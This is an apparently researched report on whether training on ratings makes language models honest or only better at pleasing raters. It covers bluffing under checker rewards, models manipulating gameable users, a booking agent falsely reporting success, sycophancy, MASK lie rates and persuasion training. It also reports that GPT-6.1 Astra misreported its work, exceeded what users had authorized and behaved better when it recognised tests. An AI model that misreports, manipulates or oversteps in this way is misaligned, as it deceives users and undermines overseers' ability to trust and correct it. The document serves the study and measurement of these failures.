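With p = 0.77, the reward for a proven bug has to be about 1.3 times the reward for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on small models in seven set-ups, including code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in constant bluffing.

Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because models got better at proving their verdicts during training. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. On one set of logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the real checker became less honest at first but recovered to between 68 and 85 percent honest verdicts, while all four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing.

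The experiments also show that a network doesn't automatically separate two kinds of question. Training models to call correct programs correct also made them call buggy programs correct, so runs slightly above the threshold drifted towards bluffing before they recovered. One model trained only on buggy programs didn't drift this way, but after 30 steps it called every correct program buggy. Rewarding honesty too heavily had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

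Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model's success rate has risen. On harder logic puzzles, three runs prepared this way ended with 78 to 82 percent honest verdicts, compared with 20 to 47 percent for three runs that had the lower reward from the start.

The models that collapsed retained the distinction between true and false verdicts. In ten of them, a probe fitted before training still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the probe's scores had shifted, so at its original cutoff it missed more than half of the puzzles on which the models had learned to bluff.

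### Simple and careful labels

Christiano would break the tie between the two policies with careful labels, based on camera footage, other records and AI assistance. In *a problem and three ideas*, he suggests that people could also label imagined events this way, such as a scene in which someone deceives the person who gives the simple labels.

The developers then build two datasets. The small one contains questions that the simple process answers correctly. The large one contains the same questions plus perhaps a tenth as many on which the careful process has exposed a mistake in the simple one's answer.

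Careful labels rule out a policy that predicts simple labels, but they do not make honesty the simplest policy. In Christiano's illustrative figures, predicting simple labels takes 1,000 bits on top of the model of the world, predicting careful labels takes 2,000, and answering honestly takes 10,000.

Christiano therefore used both datasets with the two-output network described earlier. The output that gives the answers has to fit the large dataset, but the two outputs have to agree only on the small one, and this agreement saves bits.

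| Output that gives the answers | Other output | Bits beyond the model of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple labels | 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts simple labels | At least 2,000, less what agreement saves |
| Predicts simple labels | Any | Does not fit the large dataset |

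Training favours the combination in the top row if the agreement in the fourth row saves less than 1,000 bits. Christiano expected the saving to be small because the careful process would usually defer to the simple one, but he said this assumption might be "dicey". If the saving were 1,500 bits, the fourth row could require as few as 500, and training would favour a policy that predicts careful labels.

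The lead also depends on careful labels being harder to predict than simple ones. Christiano hoped to ensure this by using AI systems in the careful process, since a model can't easily simulate another model as large as itself. He worried most that predicting even the simple labels efficiently might require similar tricks, in which case the gap could disappear.

A policy that predicts careful labels is still a conditional policy, with a higher standard for what counts as checked. It would report blackmail that shows up in the footage or the records, but not blackmail that leaves no trace in either. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up based on work with Christiano, found many problems with the proposal and could fix only some of them.

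Developers could also leave the carefully labelled questions out of training and use them only as a test. An honest policy should pass, and one that predicts simple labels would fail. But if developers retrained until some model passed, they would be selecting for the careful labels, so a policy that predicted those labels would pass too.

### Targeting the users who approve

Chatbot users differ in what they approve of, and their messages can reveal a lot about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to exploit this. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

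In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful desires, such as a temptation to take drugs. "Gameable" users approved of replies that encouraged these desires, and the rest did not. Each user had a short background suggesting either that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful desires and gave the others appropriate advice. The result did not depend on describing the gameable users as gullible.

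By the earlier calculation, with g = 0.2 and L = 1, exploiting 2 percent of users yields a net gain only if the model manipulates them more than 245 times as often as the others. The backgrounds made such a ratio possible because they separated the two groups almost perfectly. Real users give less consistent signals, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more signals to use.

When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, even though its behaviour had changed. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of the training set, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the manipulation. Developers who relied on these benchmarks could have concluded that the safety training had worked.

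Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Without the filter, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and users couldn't tell that this was false. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead discouraged users from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather. The filter caught the lies but let the discouragement through, so training reinforced the discouragement instead.

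Paid raters are harder to target individually. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters have on average. But when raters chat with the model themselves, their messages give it information about them.

The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users who behave like the simulated ones would be enough, and their results with such users making up 2 percent of the total support this. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

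Newer models differ widely in how often they push users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) measured this rate, and whether it was higher with users who were vulnerable because of, for example, distress, money or lack of knowledge. Across five conditions, the rate was between 1.4 and 2.1 percent for GPT-6.1-sol, and between 16 and 95 percent for Gemini-3-Flash. These figures suggest that a high rate is avoidable, but they describe finished models, so they don't show whether training on user approval caused the difference.

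### Less effort on tasks that are hard to check

A conditional policy could also produce careless work on tasks that are hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that, in everyday use, models "barely try" on conceptual and writing tasks that a program can't grade, and often seem to be bluffing. The post links this to a tendency to make work look successful, though it says the causes are probably partly separate. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, and a model may do poor work on such tasks because it lacks the skill.

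A comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a scenario about a future model that is "only honest about things the training process can verify". The comment also holds that current models don't choose their behaviour by modelling what the training process will reward. That may be right, but a model doesn't need such reasoning to behave differently where it is checked. If training rewards careful work on code and impressive wording in essays, the model can learn both habits without any representation of why they differ.

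*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still read current models' transcripts and judge directly whether something is wrong, which gives developers the ground truth they need to fix problems. But training depends on what raters actually check, and a rater with three minutes may approve an answer that a careful reader would reject.

### Whether honesty carries over from easy questions

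One hope is that a model trained on questions people can check will treat all other questions in the same way. Christiano calls this the naive training strategy in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. His example is an AI system that buys a stock because it expects a merger. Developers train it only on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope it will also tell them about the merger. But a policy that answered well only as long as this earned it reward would get the same reward in training.

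There is good evidence that skill carries over from easy tasks to harder ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained an evaluator on easy tasks, where human supervision was assumed to be reliable. It then used the evaluator on harder tasks, either to pick the best of several answers or as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writing the answers improved on the harder tasks without human supervision on them. The labels here are good but cover only the easy tasks, unlike in setups that train a strong model on a weak supervisor's mistaken labels.

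Skill carries over from easy problems to hard ones more readily than honesty does. A correct step in an easy problem is usually still correct in a hard one, and answering correctly earns reward on both. Honesty and persuasion rarely earn different rewards on easy questions with reliable labels, so training on those questions rarely forces a choice between them. The earlier tests of internal representations are more relevant, but their results are mixed. Training on easy questions mostly carried over to hard ones in the tests by Mallen and colleagues, but not reliably in those by Canavan and colleagues.

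### Side effects of training on checkable tasks

Training on checkable tasks can also teach a model to always give an answer, even when none exists. This happens when every training problem has an answer and only correct answers earn reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. Afterwards, the models almost never did so on unanswerable mathematics problems.

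The remedy was to make a tenth of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and to reward the model for declining to answer them. The table shows the results for ordinary training first, then for the mixed training.

| Model | Declines unanswerable mathematics | Declines unanswerable factual questions | Solves MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
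| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

After learning to decline unanswerable mathematics questions, the three larger models also began to decline unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although training had included none. This is some of the best evidence that an honest habit can spread beyond the questions developers check. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the models may also have become too quick to decline factual questions they could answer. Accuracy also fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on a set of 40 harder competition problems.

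A reward can also penalise guessing too heavily. In one set-up, Bottman and Oblomkov gave a small model school mathematics problems that it answered correctly 70 percent of the time, and used the scoring rule described earlier, which penalises wrong answers. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it ended up claiming ignorance on at least 97 percent of problems, including many it could have solved.

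Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer may avoid some of this trade-off. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only the final answer encourages overconfidence, because a model can reach the right result through unsupported steps. Their method penalises those steps but still gives credit for valid partial work. It consistently reduced hallucination across the models they tested, while correctness stayed the same or improved.

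Commercial reasoning models show a pattern that fits these experiments. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report from April 2025, gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The older model o1 answered 47 percent correctly and hallucinated on 16 percent, compared with 59 and 33 percent for o3 and 36 and 48 percent for the smaller o4-mini. If these are shares of all questions, o3 attempted 92 percent of them and o1 only 63 percent. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. With no penalty for wrong answers, o3 scores higher, but if each wrong answer loses a point, o1 leads by 31 points to 26.

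OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall and said it needed more research to understand the cause. It expected o4-mini's poor result because smaller models know less about the world. Since o1 had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the comparison can't show how much that training contributed to the difference.

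## What truthfulness and sycophancy trends show

Researchers have scored language models on truthfulness and sycophancy since about 2021. On some tests, newer models state fewer falsehoods and flatter users less. One might expect this trend if training on ratings favoured the honest policy, but a policy that was only getting better at pleasing raters could also produce it.

### What each policy predicts

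A larger model usually knows more facts and predicts people better. An honest policy uses the extra knowledge to answer correctly, and a rater-pleasing policy does the same when raters know the answer or can look it up. Scores on ordinary factual questions should therefore rise with model size under either policy. The policies differ where raters are predictably wrong, because a rater-pleasing policy matches the raters' mistakes more closely as the model grows.

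The predictions for sycophancy overlap too. Most raters can recognize when a model is repeating the user's opinion, and developers can tell raters to mark it down. A policy skilled at pleasing raters would then stop repeating opinions but keep the flattery that raters miss, such as praising an essay's structure without mentioning its fatal flaw.

An accuracy score also combines knowledge with honesty. Let k be the share of questions to which a model knows the answer, and h the share of those answers that it states truthfully. Ignoring lucky guesses,

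accuracy = k · h

A small model that has learned the answers to 60 percent of the questions (k = 0.60) and states 95 percent of those answers correctly (h = 0.95) scores 57 percent. A larger model with k = 0.90 and h = 0.80 scores 72 percent, even though it misstates a fifth of the answers it has learned, compared with a twentieth for the small model.

A plot of scores against release date mixes four changes.

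| What changes | How it could move the score | What a fair comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More knowledge, and better prediction of people | Several sizes with the same training |
| Amount of training on ratings | More of whatever raters approve | Versions of one model from before, during and after this training |
| Training against the benchmark | Familiar questions, or a familiar style of question | New, unpublished questions |
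| Date | Newer text, newer methods and different priorities at the developer | Models of the same generation |

Old benchmarks can also fail to separate the leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. On 29 of them, the leading models' scores were so close that small differences meant little.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

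An early result suggested that language models become less truthful as they get larger. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Within each model family, the largest models were generally the least truthful. In the open GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model overall, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access.

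Lin and colleagues had expected larger models to be less truthful on their test. The main models they tested were trained to predict web text, and a model that predicts such text better will also reproduce its misconceptions better. As a check, they wrote questions with the same form that didn't involve misconceptions, and larger models did better on those. Since the main models had no training on human ratings, the trend isn't evidence about RLHF.

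Two design choices may have made the decline look steeper. Answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and smaller models gave more uninformative answers. Only 21 percent of the best model's answers were both true and informative. Lin and colleagues also obtained 437 of the questions by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. Neither choice fully explains the result, because larger models, including those in the GPT-Neo/J family, still did worse on a multiple-choice version that gave no credit for uninformative answers.

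The trend later reversed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among still larger models, TruthfulQA scores rise with size. This fits Lin and colleagues' suggestion that training models to do something other than imitate text would help more than size alone. But the cause is unclear, because newer models are larger and have also had more training of several kinds, and some may have seen the questions, which have been public since 2021.

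The reversal also isn't evidence for the honest policy over the rater-pleasing one. The person who scored 94 percent was advised to spend about two minutes on each question, so a rater with a search engine could catch most of these misconceptions. A model trained only to win such a rater's approval would also learn the correct answers.

### Sycophancy, size and RLHF

In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that larger models more often repeat a user's opinion. Their questions covered politics, philosophy and research on language processing, where people disagree and there is often no correct answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same pattern in Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8 percent from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0 percent from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which trains a model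 on examples of instructions and good responses, raised agreement at every size.

Later papers disagree about what Perez and colleagues found on RLHF. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* says that RLHF increased sycophancy in Anthropic's models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) says that large pretrained models already agreed with users and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Sharma and colleagues tracked one of the same models, with 52 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning. It became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's preferences and to change its factual answers to suit the user, but how often it repeated a user's mistakes showed no clear trend. Whether RLHF raises sycophancy therefore depends partly on which kind is measured.

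The link between size and sycophancy has not held up as a general rule. According to Yao and colleagues, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that larger models in the Qwen family, from 2 to 14 billion parameters, resisted sycophancy more, but its five models also differed in post-training, which spanned three generations.

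*SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that score pictures of fantasy characters. Larger models were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy. The mismatch between a model's score and the evidence for it was less closely related to size (−0.74). The reported significance levels imply that the study had only about six models, too few to tell the two correlations apart. The results are therefore consistent with larger models dropping obvious flattery faster than unsupported praise, but they don't establish it.

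*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) found the opposite trend on difficult mathematics, where stronger models adopted wrong hints more often than weaker ones. GPT-3.5 never adopted them on hard problems but did so 24 to 32 percent of the time on easier ones, probably because it lacked the skill to defend a wrong number in a long calculation. In eight failures by a leading model, the model typically reached the correct answer in its written reasoning, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hint as its answer. Ignorance can't explain these eight failures, though the model may have read the hint as an instruction.

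Opinion questions and factual questions give different trends because larger models are better at inferring a user's opinion, and agreeing with an opinion never contradicts an answer key. On factual questions, larger models are also more likely to detect that the user is wrong.

### Harder to move, or only more certain?

A model can also look less sycophantic because it has become more certain of its answers. Yao and colleagues separate the two using the probabilities that a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question. With p₀ for the probabilities before anyone suggests an answer, the model's lead is

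gap₀ = log p₀(own answer) − log p₀(suggested answer)

They calculate the gap again after adding a suggestion to the prompt. The push is how much the gap shrinks, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap, gap₀.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60 percent and the suggested answer 20 percent, so gap₀ is 1.1. A push of 2 from the suggestion is enough to change the model's answer. After post-training, the model gives the two answers 95 and 1 percent, so gap₀ is 4.6, and even a push of 3 leaves its own answer ahead. The trained model changes its answer less often, although the suggestion has more influence on it.

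Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from before, during and after post-training. Every base model was influenced more by a claim from a professor who specialized in the subject than by one from an unreliable source. This deference therefore comes from pretraining, and some of it is reasonable, since an expert's opinion is evidence that an honest policy would also take into account.

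Giving in during a conversation had a different origin. After a model answered, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model, even among answers that the two held equally firmly. When the objection named another option, most post-trained models gave up answers they were sure of nearly as readily as those they were unsure of. A model that treated the objection as evidence should have given up its firm answers less often.

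This is better evidence about training than a comparison of finished models, because each trained version started from its base model's weights. But post-training includes imitating written examples as well as training on ratings, and other studies disagree about when the behaviour starts. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers when challenged, and another in which this behaviour grew mainly during preference training.

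### More accurate, but not more honest

To measure honesty separately from knowledge, Ren and colleagues compare what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. Their benchmark, MASK, has 1,500 examples and works in three steps:

1. Ask the model about a fact three times in neutral terms. For yes/no facts, also ask two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
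2. Give the model a task that creates a reason to misstate the fact, such as writing a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass.
3. Have another model extract the claim from each reply, and compare the claims by program. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie.

Accuracy is the share of beliefs that are true. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model does not lose points for evading the question or having no consistent belief. Human labels agreed with the automated result in 86.4 percent of 150 test cases.

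The leading models of early 2025 often lied. Of the ten that Ren and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of lying, at 27 percent. The rate was 45 percent for GPT-4o and 63 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60 with honesty scores).

Part of that decline may come from the scoring. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief about half the facts and a large one about 90 percent, and each lies in 40 percent of the cases where it has one. The small model then lies on 20 percent of all examples and the large one on 36 percent, only because the large one has beliefs about more of the facts. A fairer comparison would count only the examples on which a model has a belief. The families also differ in post-training, and Ren and colleagues think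 developers' choices, more than size, explain which models scored well.

MASK also measures something slightly different from a preference for pleasing raters. The person who asks for a misleading press statement may know that it is false, in which case the model pleases that person and deceives only the eventual readers. A high lie rate therefore shows that a model will put a request ahead of the truth, but not that it will mislead the person who judges its work. MASK counts only false statements, so a model can avoid a lie by leaving out an awkward fact.

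### What training for persuasion did to accuracy

If models are becoming better at convincing people, it matters whether the same training makes them less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on conversations about political issues between nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 19 models. The researchers measured how far each conversation changed a person's opinion and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims for accuracy. The checks were automated but agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a sample.

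A reward model fitted to 56,283 conversations predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, it chose from at least 12 possible replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive, a method called best-of-N sampling. The table shows how this and other changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
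|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies of open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B told to invent information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Selecting for persuasion did lower accuracy, though only slightly. The two GPT-4o releases differed much more, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything that it changed between them, so this isn't a clean test of training for persuasion. (Both came before the flattering update of April 2025.)

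Hackenburg and colleagues trained a set of open models for conversation in the same way, so that mainly their scale varied. Ten times as much computing power in pretraining made these models 1.8 points more persuasive, and the larger models were also more accurate. Selecting for persuasion, by contrast, made models more persuasive but less accurate. A plot of finished commercial models would not have shown this difference.

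The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and the last row of the table suggests that falsehoods don't persuade people better than facts do. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent. Listeners therefore heard roughly 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, but also 6.6 inaccurate ones instead of 0.9. The reward favoured saying more, rather than inventing things as such, and did not penalize the errors that came with it.

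In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that newer models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The models' effect on charitable donations was also more than three times that of the canvassers. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' message length and writing speed, the models no longer out-persuaded debaters who had practised against the AI.

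Again, the number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. The total number explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion between 13 conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Listeners could barely detect errors. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

Listeners like these would approve correct claims and convincing wrong ones at nearly the same rate, so training on their reactions would favour whichever kind is easier to produce. True claims may be just as easy for a model that knows the subject well, and some models in the study were more accurate than the human persuaders. Paid raters are also better able to catch false claims than these listeners, who chatted for about 14 minutes and were not told to check anything.

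Honesty may even make a model more persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' own views before assigning them sides in debates, and found that they argued more convincingly for positions they already held. The questions were subjective, so holding a view did not mean being right. But if the result carries over to facts, a model that knows the truth would defend it more easily than a falsehood, and growing knowledge would favour honesty.

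### What OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, partly because of how it described its own work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not publicly identify.

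Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the model could complete more complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing, so in this case, greater ability did not bring more honest reports. Rewards for finishing tasks may have also rewarded reports that made tasks sound finished, but the news coverage gives neither deception rates nor details of the training, and OpenAI had not yet found the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This suggests that OpenAI expects further training to fix the problem, but whether that training produces honest reports or just false ones that are harder to detect will depend on what the graders can check.

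The next model gives some reason for concern. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. A reader who sees only the report cannot notice such an omission, and a benchmark like MASK would not count it as a lie.

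A developer's choice of test cases can hide this kind of change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a hallucination test on cases that users had flagged. This is a sensible way to find errors that bother people, but users can flag only the errors they notice.

### Measurements that would tell the policies apart

A fall in noticed errors fits both policies, as an invented example shows. Each figure is a share of all answers.

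| | Errors that raters notice | Errors that raters miss | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Later model, more honest | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Later model, better at pleasing raters | 2% | 12% | 14% |

Both later models score the same on a test based on raters' complaints. Both improve even on a test with a perfect answer key, because the rater-pleasing model also makes fewer errors overall than its predecessor.

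Counting the errors that raters miss would help, but it isn't enough. A more knowledgeable honest model may correct its easy mistakes first, so that most of the remaining ones are subtle. Researchers therefore also need to know which errors contradict what the model believes. They could measure h, the share of known answers that a model states truthfully, separately for questions that raters can check and questions that they can't. The effect of training on ratings would then be

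tilt = (change in h where raters can check) − (change in h where they can't)

Suppose h starts at 92 percent on checkable questions and 90 percent on the others. If training raises both by 4 points, the tilt is zero and the model has become more honest on both. If h rises to 97 percent on checkable questions and falls to 80 percent on the others, the tilt is 15 points, which is what a conditional policy would produce. In both cases, a test that used only checkable questions would show an improvement.

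Researchers would have to take these measurements on the same model at several points during its training on ratings, and repeat them on models of a few different sizes trained on the same data. They would need secret questions with known answers, and a separate group of raters to show which false answers people approve of. Wen and colleagues' experiment with long stories had the raters and the answers, but didn't measure what the model believed.

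That measure is the weakest part of the plan. If training on ratings has led a model to repeat a misconception in every setting, it will also repeat it in response to neutral questions, and MASK will classify it as an honest mistake. Indirect questions can help because they make the model use a fact instead of stating it. For example, a model that names the wrong capital but gives directions to the right one probably has the correct answer stored. Internal probes could provide a second check, as long as researchers test them on cases where the model gives in to a user.

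A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did, so a good score may not reflect how it behaves outside tests. Agents' reports on ordinary work avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare an agent's account of a finished task with the log of its actions. The log shows what the agent did and which error messages it received, so researchers don't have to guess whether it had the information it left out.
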